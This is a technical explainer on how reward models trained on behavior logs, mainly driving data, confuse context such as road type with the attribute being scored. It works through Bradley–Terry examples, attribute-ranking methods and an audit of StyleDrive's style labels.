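# Confusing context with preference in reward models learned from behavior logs

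## How a reward model can mistake context for a preference

A reward model is a learned function that scores behavior. Developers use its scores to train or select a policy, the rule by which an agent such as a robot, a driverless car or a chatbot chooses its actions. Reward models are useful when people can recognize good behavior but can't write a formula for it, as with a smooth ride or a helpful answer. The model learns from behavior that people have judged, and the policy then learns from the model, so an error in the scores carries over into the agent's behavior.

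Much of the available data on behavior comes from behavior logs, which record what people did in everyday use, in situations nobody assigned them to. In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) used windshield-mounted recorders to assemble a log of 975 hours of driving by 465 people in 115 car models. Chatbot conversations provide similar records, and *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained directly on them perform as well as conventional ones or better.

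A log mixes attributes with context, and a reward model has to keep them apart. An attribute is a quality of behavior that people care about and that comes in degrees, such as how aggressively someone drives or how softly a robot moves. The context is the situation in which the behavior took place, such as the road type, traffic, vehicle or kind of prompt. If most of the aggressive driving in a log happened on motorways, a model meant to score aggressiveness can end up scoring whether the car is on a motorway instead.

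### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to compare two pieces of behavior than to grade one, so reward models commonly learn from pairs. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item is preferred. *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who proposed it independently in 1952. With r for the score, the formula is

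P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the scoring function to minimize the loss

L = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

summed over all pairs in the data. The loss falls as winners pull ahead of losers.

As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only differences between scores. Both chatbot answers in a pair usually respond to the same prompt, so any amount that depends only on the prompt also cancels, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Likewise, if both driving clips in a pair come from the same kind of context, a bonus for motorways cancels, and raising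 it does not reduce the loss. But two clips drawn at random from a driving log often come from different roads. The bonus then stays in the loss, and training raises it whenever that helps to separate winners from losers.

### The causal graph

In driving data, context affects behavior, since people drive faster on motorways. Behavior affects the label, since a judge calls a clip aggressive when the driver tailgates. Context may also affect the label directly, if the judge or the labeling rule treats driving on fast roads as aggressive in itself. Both context and behavior affect the features that the model receives as input. A camera image shows lanes and crash barriers, and even a speed trace reveals the type of road. The model is trained on the features and labels, without information about these causal relationships.

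A confounder is a variable that influences both the recorded situation or behavior and the judgment of it. Road type is a confounder when it affects both the driving and the label, and the driver can be another. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without causing it. A crash barrier in the picture might be one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) presents a graph for robot tasks in which some features determine the true reward and others do not affect it. The two groups can still correlate because they share a cause or because the data collection was lopsided. Causal confusion occurs when a learned model relies on a correlate of the label instead of its cause. The standard example is a driving program that learns to brake when its own brake light is on.

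Labels in real driving data vary with context. In *StyleDrive* (2025), a collection of road scenes with style labels, 32.4% of lane changes are labeled "aggressive", compared with 6.2% of scenes on countryside roads. Lane changes may really bring out aggressive driving, so the gap doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, but it does let a model partly predict the label by recognizing the scene.

### Motorways and towns: a worked example

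Suppose 45% of the clips in a log show aggressive driving on a motorway, 45% calm driving in town, 5% aggressive driving in town and 5% calm driving on a motorway. Each comparison pairs a random aggressive clip with a random calm one and counts the aggressive clip as the winner. Nine in ten aggressive clips come from a motorway and nine in ten calm clips come from a town, and these proportions determine how often each kind of pair occurs. The last column of the table gives the difference in score between the two clips for a model with two weights, *a* for an aggressive clip and *m* for a motorway.

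| Aggressive clip | Calm clip | Share of pairs | Scorer that sees only the road | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| motorway | town | 81% | right | a + m |
| motorway | motorway | 9% | tied | a |
| town | town | 9% | tied | a |
| town | motorway | 1% | wrong | a − m |

A scorer given only the road ranks 81% of pairs correctly, ties on 18% and gets 1% wrong. Breaking ties at random brings its accuracy to 90%. On pairs from the same road, its accuracy is 50%, which is chance level.

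Pukdee and colleagues show that when winners and losers are drawn independently of each other, an item's Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. The model therefore gives "motorway" a score of log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, and "town" a score of about −2.2. The gap of 4.4 corresponds to a 98.8% probability that a motorway clip beats a town clip. This figure correctly describes the behavior log, where the motorway clip is the aggressive one in 81 of every 82 pairs from different roads.

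Held-out accuracy, meaning accuracy on unseen examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, does not reveal this problem, because the held-out clips have the same mix of roads. The 90% result also generalizes to other shares. If a fraction q of aggressive clips comes from motorways and the same fraction of calm clips comes from towns, the road-only scorer's accuracy is q² + q(1 − q), which equals q. In a log where q is 98%, the scorer would look almost perfect.

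The error appears when a policy trains on the scores. On a fixed route through town, every way of driving earns the same score, so the policy gets no guidance about how to drive. If the policy can choose its route, it can change its score only by taking different roads. Tien and colleagues call this kind of failure reward misidentification, in which the learned reward predicts held-out labels well but produces bad behavior when optimized.

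### When the data cannot decide

In the log as described, a model that receives both the driving and the road can still find the right answer. The 18% of pairs from the same road reward only the weight *a*, and the 1% of reversed pairs count against *m*. Now remove the two 5% groups. Every remaining pair sets an aggressive motorway clip against a calm town clip, and every score difference is a + m. The likelihood of n such pairs is

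σ(a + m)ⁿ,

which depends on the sum of the two weights and on nothing else. A model with a = 4 and m = 0 scores aggressiveness. A model with a = 0 and m = 4 scores motorways. A model with a = −1 and m = 5 prefers the calmer of two drivers on the same road. All three fit the data equally well, whether n is a hundred or a hundred million.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for scores that are weighted sums of features. Two sets of weights produce identical choice probabilities when the difference between them has no effect on any of the contrasts between compared items. More comparisons can distinguish the two sets only if they include a new kind of contrast. In principle, a single kind of same-road pair is enough to separate *a* from *m*.

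The missing condition is overlap, also called positivity, which requires every combination of attribute and context to occur in the data. It is one of several formal conditions for drawing causal conclusions from preference data. Overlap is a matter of degree, and Pukdee and colleagues measure something close to it, which they call connectivity. Roughly, connectivity is how far two candidate scoring functions disagree on the training comparisons, relative to how far they disagree on the cases that matter later, for the pair where this ratio is lowest. In the reduced log, the aggressiveness scorer and the motorway scorer don't disagree on any training comparison, so connectivity is zero and there is no guarantee on the error, however much data is collected.

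Without overlap, the data alone don't determine the weights, which can then depend on the units of the inputs. Gradient descent that starts from zero raises each weight in proportion to the size of its input. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, the weights come out equal, and the model happens to rank same-road pairs correctly. If the road input is rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the road accounts for 100/101 of the score difference.

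An experiment by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, comes close to this case. Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same color. They then tested the learned reward with the colors swapped. When the number of comparisons per task increased from 200 to 2,000, the accuracy of a standard Bradley–Terry model rose from 57.3% to 69.3% for picking up the cube, and from 66.7% to 76.7% for placing it. The gain is modest for ten times the data, and part of it may come from overlap between tasks, since one model learned both and the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task.

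### Four routes to the error

Reward models arrive at context by different routes, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

**A rule computed the label from context.** Hand labeling is expensive, so researchers often generate labels automatically. The pipeline in *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) marks car-following as aggressive using thresholds on speed and on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course or speed. Time to collision is a useful measure of the driver's style, but speed depends mostly on the road. Zheng, Yu and colleagues checked the StyleDrive labels in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) and found that the clips labeled "conservative" had a median speed of 0.45 meters per second, so many of the cars were hardly moving.

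A similar problem occurs in chat logs. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) examines recorded actions, such as copying an answer, as signs of approval. But a satisfied user may copy nothing, and users are more likely to copy some answers than others, regardless of quality. In all these cases, a model that learns the context has learned its labels correctly. The problem is in the labels themselves, so neither a larger log nor overlap helps.

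**The label is right, but context is easier to learn.** Neural networks can favor a feature because it is easier to learn, even when another feature is just as useful. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known 2020 test in which each image combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to predict the class perfectly, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their output. Larger networks, regularization and ensembles made no difference.

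That test had no overlap, so no example in the data contradicted the digit. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied the harder case in which the easy feature is also the less reliable one. They built data with a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that agreed less often but had a much larger amplitude in the input. When the shortcut agreed with the label 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network initially learns a sufficiently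 strong and frequent spurious feature faster than the true one.

Whether more data fixes this depends on overlap. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the learner minimizes the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to specify the labels that the rule fails to predict. In the motorway example, the road-only rule leaves about 0.26 bits per pair unexplained, while a rule that measures aggressiveness perfectly leaves almost none. If the aggressiveness rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description only after about 39,000 pairs. Without the two 5% groups, the road-only rule explains every label, so the aggressiveness rule never gives a shorter total, however many pairs are added.

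Measurement error gives context a more lasting advantage. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), preferences depend only on the content of an answer, but the reward model receives a noisy measure of content and the exact length. The model therefore gives weight to length as well. The same happens with driving logs. Suppose a sensor reads aggressiveness correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the road, while the road agrees with the label 90% of the time. The formula for Bradley–Terry scores then gives a motorway clip that reads as calm a score of 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.8, and a town clip that reads as aggressive a score of −0.8. These scores give the best available prediction for that log, so even unlimited data would not change them.

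**Certain people seek out certain contexts.** Drivers choose their cars, routes and hours. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may seem to recognize a driver when it has recognized the car or the driver's usual roads. Here the person is the confounder. Suppose that impatient people prefer motorways, and that each clip carries a label describing its driver. Motorways will then predict impatience even if every label is accurate. An intervention, such as assigning drivers to roads at random, would make the road independent of the person, but a behavior log by definition contains no such assignment. Similarly, chat users who ask specialist questions may also want specialist answers.

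**The right degree of an attribute depends on context.** A speed of 100 km/h is normal on a motorway but reckless in town. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. The outward signs of an attribute also vary with context. *NOVA* (2026) fits car-following models to several thousand drivers and finds that aggressive drivers stand out most in the transition between congestion and free flow, and less in steady traffic.

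This fourth case cannot be fixed by withholding context from the model, which is the obvious defense against the other three routes. A model that receives only speed must give 100 km/h the same score on the motorway and in town, so it is wrong on one of the two roads. Suppose that the ideal speed is 120 km/h on the motorway and 50 in town, and that the score falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. With equal numbers of clips from both roads, the speed with the best average score is 85 km/h, which obstructs traffic on the motorway and endangers people in town. Context can be left out safely only if it adds the same amount to every score in a given setting, because that amount cancels in a matched comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that context rarely has such a simple effect.

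Alternatively, a reward model can measure behavior relative to its context without rewarding the context itself. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) measures speed as the deviation from the permitted maximum, so 100 km/h is 30 below the limit on a 130 km/h motorway and 50 above it on a 50 km/h town road. Wang and colleagues sort one-minute stretches of driving into six contexts, such as car-following or urban driving, and mark a behavior as high when it exceeds the 80th percentile within its own context. However, this method marks about a fifth of the driving in every context as high, so if aggressive drivers really do gather on fast roads, it hides that difference.

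## Ranking behavior clips by attribute

Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, turned comparisons of behavior clips into rewards that users can adjust one attribute at a time, for example to make a household robot walk more softly at night. They wanted to save effort, because in ordinary preference learning each new user may have to compare hundreds of pairs of clips, and each answer shows only which clip is better. They instead have the agent's builders rank clips by attribute in advance, so later users only say "softer" or "smaller steps" until the behavior suits them.

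Later systems have replaced much of this method, but several still learn an attribute score from ranked clips. Behavior logs seem like an easy source of such clips, so it is important to know what a score learned from them measures.

### The global version

The builders rank a set of clips separately for each attribute. A neural network then learns a strength score, ζ(τ, α), for attribute α in clip τ. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, with "shows more of α" in place of "is preferred".

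The network gives a number to each moment of the clip, and ζ is the sum of these numbers. This puts all clips on one scale per attribute, which is why this version is called global. A walking clip might score −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size.

An agent could train directly on the strength score, with a single reward at the end of each attempt for coming close to the desired scores. Guan and colleagues note that such a reward is usually hard to optimize, so they train another network that takes the desired scores as input and gives a reward at every moment.

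This reward network needs no further human labels. The procedure draws three clips at random, τ₀, τ₁ and τ₂, and uses the scores of τ₀ as the target. If v(τ) is the list of all attribute scores of a clip, then τ₁ beats τ₂ when

‖v(τ₁) − v(τ₀)‖ < ‖v(τ₂) − v(τ₀)‖ − ξ,

where ξ is a small margin. In other words, the clip closer to the target wins, and near-ties get no ordering. The reward network learns from these generated labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

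A user finds the right setting by binary search. The agent begins halfway between the lowest and highest scores in the data. The search drops the lower half of the range if the user says "more" and the upper half if the user says "less".

### The local version

The global reward needs a fixed list of attributes. The local version avoids this by learning how to edit behavior, without a strength score. The builders supply pairs of clips, each with an anchor clip and a changed clip that has a small but noticeable difference in one attribute and is otherwise as similar as possible.

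The reward network receives the anchor, the name of the attribute and the direction of change. Training teaches the network to score the changed clip higher than other clips drawn at random from the dataset. A user can then move the behavior in small steps by repeating "softer".

### Results on synthetic clips

Guan and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks with nine attributes in total:

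- a walking robot (step size and softness)
- a robot arm (speed and instability)
- a car changing lanes (sharpness of steering and distance to the following vehicle)
- a crawling snake (width of the bend, compression and speed)

All the clips came from hard-coded motions or from agents trained on hand-designed rewards. In the walking task, a formula based on the speed of the robot's feet stood in for human judgments of softness.

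Each task had 20 target behaviors that did not occur in the dataset. A trial succeeded if the agent came within a set tolerance of the target after at most 500 answers from the user. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten steps. The table gives the success rate and the average number of answers in successful trials.

| Task | Global version | Local version | Ordinary preference learning |
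|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 95%, 3.95 answers | 70%, 7.07 answers | 100%, 162.3 answers |
| Robot arm | 100%, 2.8 answers | 70%, 12.23 answers | 60%, 159.5 answers |
| Snake | 85%, 4.17 answers | 55%, 6.45 answers | 5%, no average given |
| Walking | 100%, 3.75 answers | 95%, 5.47 answers | 100%, 84.6 answers |

In the three tasks with averages for both methods, ordinary preference learning needed 23 to 57 times as many answers as the global version. That comparison excludes the builders' work. The global version needed about 200 ranked clips to learn two attributes, and the local version about 200 pairs. If ranking a clip takes about as much effort as answering one comparison, the answers saved by the global version make up for the ranking work by the second or third user. The global version's low answer counts are also consistent with binary search, since repeatedly halving a range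 of five to ten steps takes about three answers.

With a tolerance five to ten times stricter, success fell to 55% to 80% of trials for the global version and 25% to 45% for the local version. Both versions were also less reliable near the extremes, such as very soft walking. Guan and colleagues attributed the global version's failures there mainly to the reward network, because the strength score still followed their hand-designed measures at the extremes.

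### How a road-type error would spread

Each task in these experiments involved one skill in one kind of setting, so the score had little context to learn by mistake. Everyday driving involves many skills and settings. Guan and colleagues name the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of recorded driving, as a possible source of clips. They also write that any random subset of clips with distinct behaviors can train the global version. They did not test this, but we can use the method's equations to work out what would happen.

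In the motorway-and-town log, the road matches the driving style in nine clips out of ten. A strength score that had learned only the road would give two clips from the same road equal scores and leave them unordered, so none of the generated labels would compare two ways of driving on the same road. If the clips came from different roads, the one from the target's road would always rank higher.

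These labels are less accurate than the score that produced them. Among pairs from different roads that really differ in aggressiveness, the road-only score misranks about 1%. The generated labels are wrong for 11% of such pairs, because the target clip can also be an exception to its road's usual style. For example, if the target is a calm motorway clip, the labels rank an aggressive motorway clip above a calm town clip, although the town clip is closer in style.

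A score that depends on both the driving and the road causes a subtler problem. Suppose aggressiveness adds between 0 and 1 to the score and a motorway adds 2. Town clips then score between 0 and 1, and motorway clips between 2 and 3. The user's search starts at 1.5. If the reward network has learned the distances correctly, this setting produces the most aggressive driving available in town and the calmest on the motorway.

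The user can correct this in town by lowering the setting to 0.5, which gives moderate driving. But when the car joins a motorway, 0.5 again gives the calmest driving available. Feedback can therefore compensate for the effect of one road, but the corrected setting does not carry over to another.

Guan and colleagues could check their strength score against hand-designed measures of each attribute. A driving log has no such measure of aggressiveness. Testing the reward network on more labels generated from the same score would not help, since those labels also contain the score's error. To check the score, people would have to rank new pairs of clips from the same road.

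In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) extended the method and relied even more heavily on the score. They trained a strength score on crowdsourced comparisons, used it to label a whole dataset of simulated movement, and trained a planner on the labeled data. One of their main tests used the same score to measure how closely the planner matched its targets, so an error in the score would affect both the training and the test.

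As an independent check, Dong and colleagues also had 424 people sort shuffled videos of the agent at three strengths of an attribute. People sorted 85% correctly when the score came from human comparisons, and 74% when it came from labels written by a script. This is good evidence that the score captured visible differences in how the simulated bodies moved. The check doesn't test confusion with context, because the attributes were qualities such as speed and stride length in standard locomotion tasks.

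### Pairs that differ in one attribute

The local version's pairs resemble matched comparisons. If the builders keep the road type fixed, a motorway anchor is always paired with a changed clip that is also from a motorway, so the road type cannot explain the difference between the two clips.

However, the Bradley–Terry loss compares the changed clip with a randomly drawn clip, and the anchor is only an input. In a log with equal numbers of motorway and town clips, half of the random clips come from a different road than the anchor. The network can reject these by recognizing the road, so it may learn nothing about driving from them. This shortcut does little harm on a fixed route, where every way of driving gets the same bonus, but it wastes much of the data. Drawing the random clips from the anchor's road too would make every comparison matched.

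Such pairs are hard to collect. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the builders must choose them carefully, and that people can disagree about what counts as a minimal change. Finding them in a log is harder still. In the motorway-and-town example, 18% of the pairs of an aggressive and a calm clip come from the same road. If traffic has five equally common levels, unrelated to road or style, and the clips must match on traffic too, only 3.6% of the pairs remain. Matching the driver and the vehicle would reduce the share further. Aggressive drivers also tend to change their speed, distance and steering together, so few of the remaining pairs would differ in a single attribute.

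The alternative is to create the pairs by intervention. Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDrive*, had 15 people drive routes in a simulator. Each person drove each of their routes three times in random order, once each with instructions to drive conservatively, neutrally and aggressively. The average speeds were 9.8, 13.2 and 17.5 miles per hour, respectively. Since the driver and the route stayed the same, the instruction is the most plausible cause of the difference.

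The resulting dataset covers 55 routes but contains only about two hours of driving, far less than an everyday log such as *DriveDNA*. Its aggressive driving may also differ from how impatient people drive in everyday life, because the drivers were following instructions to drive as fast as possible without crashing, to tailgate and to cut off merging vehicles.

Srewa and colleagues' driving agent looks up human examples of the requested style and imitates them. They did not train a reward model on these drives. On separate test routes, the agent's average speed rose by 19.8% from the conservative to the aggressive setting, whereas the human drivers' speed had risen by 79%.

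### A direction of aggression among drivers

Another way to control for context is to put every driver on the same road. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) recorded 30 people driving for ten minutes each on a simulated two-lane highway in light traffic. Four of them were professional drivers who also demonstrated aggressive and cautious styles. From these drives, a neural network learned an embedding (a list of three numbers that summarizes how a person drives), which it used to predict the driver's speed, following distance and lane changes.

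Part of the network also had to predict the driver's self-reported aggressiveness, taken from a questionnaire, from the embedding alone. This gave the embedding a direction along which predicted aggression increases. Moving a driver's embedding in that direction makes that person's driving style more aggressive, and moving it the other way makes it more cautious.

Schrum and colleagues tested this with 24 new participants. Those further along the direction drove faster (correlation 0.49), changed lanes more often (0.47) and kept shorter time gaps (−0.46). Participants also rated the shifted versions as more aggressive or less aggressive, as intended.

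Two other measures, the minimum distance to the car ahead and the share of time in the left lane, had no significant correlation with the direction. The first is surprising because people often associate close following with aggression. Schrum and colleagues suggest that their drivers could always change lanes, so they never had to stay behind a slow car. On a congested road, the same people might have tailgated. Also, with only 24 drivers, a correlation below about 0.4 would not be statistically significant, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate link.

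The direction thus describes aggression on an open highway and may not transfer to other roads. The network's inputs are also limited to speeds and distances, without the road type or speed limit. If the same network were trained on an everyday log, its embedding would encode much of the difference between a motorway commuter and a town driver as a difference in style.

### Tests in mixed contexts

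Researchers have since built systems that control attributes across many kinds of scene, but their tests show little about whether a learned score confuses the attribute with the scene. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that comes closest to the global version. The system uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn an aggressiveness value from randomly paired moments of simulated driving, in scenes that include intersections, roundabouts and straight roads.

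A formula scores the two moments in each pair to determine which is more aggressive. The score rises with speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 meters, it also rises with closeness to that vehicle and deviation from the lane. Driving on a fast road therefore raises the score even if the driver is calm.

Liu and colleagues report that the same setting can seem more or less aggressive to the same person in different scenes. The setting might produce full acceleration from a standstill in one scene and a slow turn at an intersection in another. A score that partly reflects the road would produce this kind of mismatch, though they saw it in example drives and did not measure it. Their numerical test of style compares human and generated drives using the learned value itself, so it cannot detect the problem. They suggest a scoring formula that takes the scene into account.

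Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, take the scene into account. They recorded 30 people driving in the same 20 simulated scenarios. For training on style instructions, they use a language model to propose weights for safety, efficiency and comfort for each style in each scenario, so the preferred speed can differ between a merge and a pedestrian crossing. Srewa and colleagues object that such weights reflect the language model's assumptions about a style, and that real drivers may behave differently.

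*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) conditions policies on up to six attributes at once. It sorts attempts into quartiles by measured quantities, such as the number of steps to success, so it has no learned strength score that could pick up the context. Its six-attribute experiment uses demonstrations with fixed object positions, so the context varies little.

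Zheng and colleagues compare driving styles across mixed scenes without confusing style with scene. They treat six trained driving programs as six drivers and run them all on the same set of about 12,000 scenes. For each program, they take the median of measures such as peak acceleration, braking and jerk, and express its distance from the human median in standard deviations. The average distances range from −0.01 for the program closest to human driving to 2.70 for the harshest. Because the scenes are the same for every program, they cannot explain these differences. This comparison is possible because every program can be run on every scene, while a log records each scene with only one driver.

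## Driving-style labels that follow speed

Training a reward model for driving style requires recorded driving labeled as aggressive or calm. Such labels are hard to produce because a log shows only one driver per scene. *StyleDrive* produces them with a combination of rules, an AI model and human checks. In an October 2026 audit, Zheng and colleagues found that the labels are only weakly related to how hard people accelerate or brake, and that most cars labeled "conservative" are hardly moving.

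### How StyleDrive labels a scene

The dataset contains nearly 30,000 scenes from OpenScene, a collection of real driving by more than 16 people in Singapore and the United States. A program first uses detailed road maps to sort the scenes into eleven types, such as lane following, intersections and crosswalks. A vision-language model, an AI that takes in video and text, then adds what the maps can't show, such as a car ahead, a crossing pedestrian or a merging vehicle.

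Rules then assign a driving style based on the car's motion. They use speed, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead, among other measurements, and the researchers set the thresholds from the distribution of these measurements in each kind of scene. On countryside roads, the rules label driving "aggressive" if average speed is high, peak acceleration is high or acceleration is very uneven, and "conservative" only if speed is low and acceleration is even. At crosswalks, a very low average speed (the example given is below 2 meters per second) makes a scene "conservative" regardless of the other measurements.

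The vision-language model also judges the driving style from the video, the scene description and the motion data. One question it answers is whether the car appears cautious given how the pedestrians are moving.

*StyleDrive* labels a scene aggressive if either the rules or the model does, conservative only if both do, and normal otherwise. The researchers chose this policy after inspecting disagreements by hand. They found that the rules and the model each detected real cases of aggression that the other missed, and that the model tended to confuse conservative with normal driving at low speeds. People also reviewed borderline cases. The final labels are 14.6% aggressive, 79.8% normal and 5.5% conservative.

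Zheng and colleagues call these labels scenario-aware, with good reason. The thresholds differ between kinds of scene, and some also depend on the traffic. For example, a moderately brisk entry to a roundabout can count as aggressive if another vehicle is about to merge. The vision-language model also takes the scene as input. If all this worked perfectly, "aggressive" would mean "aggressive for this situation", and the road's usual speed would not affect the label.

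However, the scene types describe the road better than they describe the traffic. For intersections with signals, the listed inputs include turn direction, pedestrians and the car ahead, but not the color of the light. A driver waiting at a red light is slow and smooth and keeps a safe gap, which are also the criteria for labeling a driver conservative.

The thresholds also leave the share of aggressive scenes uneven across scene types, ranging from zero in car parks to 37.3% on "special interior roads", such as the grounds of hotels and hospitals. Percentile thresholds set within each context, like those of Wang and colleagues, would have made the shares roughly equal.

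*StyleDrive* presents better planning scores as evidence that its labels are valid, but they are weak evidence that the labels describe style. Its developers added each scene's label to the inputs of four programs that plan a car's path. Three of the four scored higher on a benchmark of safety, comfort and progress, and the best rose from 79.33 to 84.10 points. But when the developers gave this program the same label in every scene, it still scored 83.04 with "aggressive", 83.52 with "normal" and 83.90 with "conservative". Most of the gain remained even though the label no longer carried any information about the scene. The labels may still have helped during training.

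The same program's paths also came 14% closer to the human ones when it had the labels. Any label computed from the human driver's motion would bring them closer, including one that recorded only speed.

### What the labels explain

Zheng and colleagues took the human paths from a test set of about 12,000 scenes, grouped them by label and calculated the effect size, which is the share of the variation in driving that the groups explain. It was 0.006 for peak acceleration and 0.012 for peak deceleration, so the labels explain about 1% of the variation. When they grouped the same paths by speed instead, the effect sizes were 0.38 to 0.40.

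For two groups of equal size, an effect size of 0.006 means their averages differ by only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the groups overlap almost completely. An effect size of 0.39 means the averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations.

The low figures are surprising because the rules use acceleration directly. Four in five scenes are labelled "normal", which limits how much of the variation the label can explain. Even so, a label with these proportions would explain about 60% of the variation if it sorted scenes perfectly by a measure with a bell-shaped distribution.

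Another possible explanation is that the labels are relative to the scene, so the same acceleration can be aggressive in one place and normal in another. Suppose speed stands in for the scene and explains 39% of the variation. A label that sorted perfectly among scenes of similar speed could then explain about 60% of the remaining 61%, or 37% of the total. Neither explanation comes close to accounting for a figure of 1%.

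Zheng and colleagues also controlled for the scene directly. They predicted two driving scores from the scenario, the turn, the car ahead and the road, then added the label and measured how much more of the variation it explained. The assertiveness score combines acceleration, braking and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), as in their comparison of driving programs. The proximity score reflects how close the car comes to other road users in space and time. For comparison, they repeated the analysis with driver identity instead of the label, using a separate set of paths from 16 "drivers".

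| Share of variation explained | Style label | Driver identity |
|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration | 0.006 | 0.275 |
| Peak deceleration | 0.012 | 0.287 |
| Assertiveness | 0.063 | 0.270 |
| Assertiveness, added to scene variables | 0.037 | 0.232 |
| Proximity, added to scene variables | 0.000 | 0.065 |

The label thus explains an extra 3.7% of the variation in assertiveness once the scene is known, and driver identity an extra 23.2%.

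The scenes labeled "conservative" are the clearest evidence that the labels follow speed. Their median speed is 0.45 meters per second, about a third of walking pace. In 77.5% of them the car was nearly stationary, moving at less than 2 meters per second. The label also applies to 87% of all scenes in which the car was fully stopped, even though a stopped car shows almost nothing about its driver's style.

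The evidence is weaker for the labels as a whole. They explain only 8.8% of the variation in average speed, though that is more than they explain for peak acceleration or deceleration. Zheng and colleagues also report a moderate link between the labels and six speed groups, with a Cramér's V of 0.34 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match). Their claim that speed dominates the labels fits "conservative" well, but they give no comparable figures for "aggressive".

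A reward model trained to prefer "conservative" scenes would therefore learn mostly to reward standing still, and a policy could raise its score by not driving. Dropping the nearly stationary scenes could fix this, but it would leave only about 370 of roughly 1,650 conservative scenes if the audit's proportions hold for the whole dataset.

### Programs in place of drivers

The comparison with driver identity is the weakest part of the audit, although it looks like the most damaging result. Of the 16 "drivers", 15 are planning programs, including Zheng and colleagues' own base model, and the other is the human reference, which pools everyone who drove the recorded cars. The 23.2% therefore mostly measures how much programs differ, and people may differ less.

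Some of the programs drive in ways that few people would. The median peak acceleration is 0.24 meters per second squared for the human paths and 2.04 for the program DiffusionDriveV2, about eight times as high. DiffusionDriveV2's forward jerk is 14 times the human value. Another program, GoalFlow, is nearly as harsh, while four others have peak accelerations close to the human value. A few harsh programs could therefore account for much of the effect of "driver identity".

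The two sets of paths also differ in that each program drove every scene, while each human path comes from a single scene and has a single label. If the scene variables leave out a red light or a queue, the omission affects all the programs alike but can distort the result for the labels in either direction.

Driver identity explains only 0.5% of the variation in average speed, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the road and traffic determine it. But the programs plan only a few seconds ahead, starting from the speed of the recorded car, so their speeds have little chance to differ. Srewa and colleagues built an agent that imitates human examples of a requested style. On a benchmark where its actions affect the whole drive, it was on average 19.8% faster in the aggressive style than in the conservative one. Speed is therefore part of style when the road is the same, and a good label should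 account for it.

A fairer test would compare people on identical roads. StyleDrive can't provide one because, as *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, it doesn't record who was driving. For that paper, 50 people drove the same four one-kilometer routes in a simulator. Each person drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice. The repeats make it possible to separate a driver's habits from chance variation between drives.

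Dong and colleagues then rescale each measure of style within each route. Because everyone drove every route, this can't hide differences between drivers who prefer different roads, as it could in an everyday log. With data like these, researchers could measure how much of the variation the identity of the human driver explains, which would be a better figure to compare with the labels' 3.7%.

Zheng and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because they propose a method to replace such labels. That is a reason for caution about the comparison with programs, which they use to argue for their method. The speed of the "conservative" scenes and the effect sizes for human driving do not depend on that comparison.

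### Style as a difference within a scene

The proposed method treats style as a direction in a planning program's internal representation, the list of numbers that it computes from a scene before choosing a path. Zheng and colleagues train a copy of a base planner to imitate one of six other programs. For a scene x, the style direction of program p is

Δh_p(x) = h_p(x) − h₀(x),

where h₀ is the base planner's representation of the scene and h_p is the imitating copy's. Both describe the same scene, so whatever the scene contributes equally to each cancels in the subtraction, like a motorway bonus in a matched comparison. Adding a fraction of the difference back to h₀ gives a weaker version of the style.

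This works well for harshness. At full strength, the direction learned from DiffusionDriveV2 raises the assertiveness score from 0.47 to 3.24, while average speed rises by only 5%. If the label mainly followed speed, the score could not rise this much with so little change in speed.

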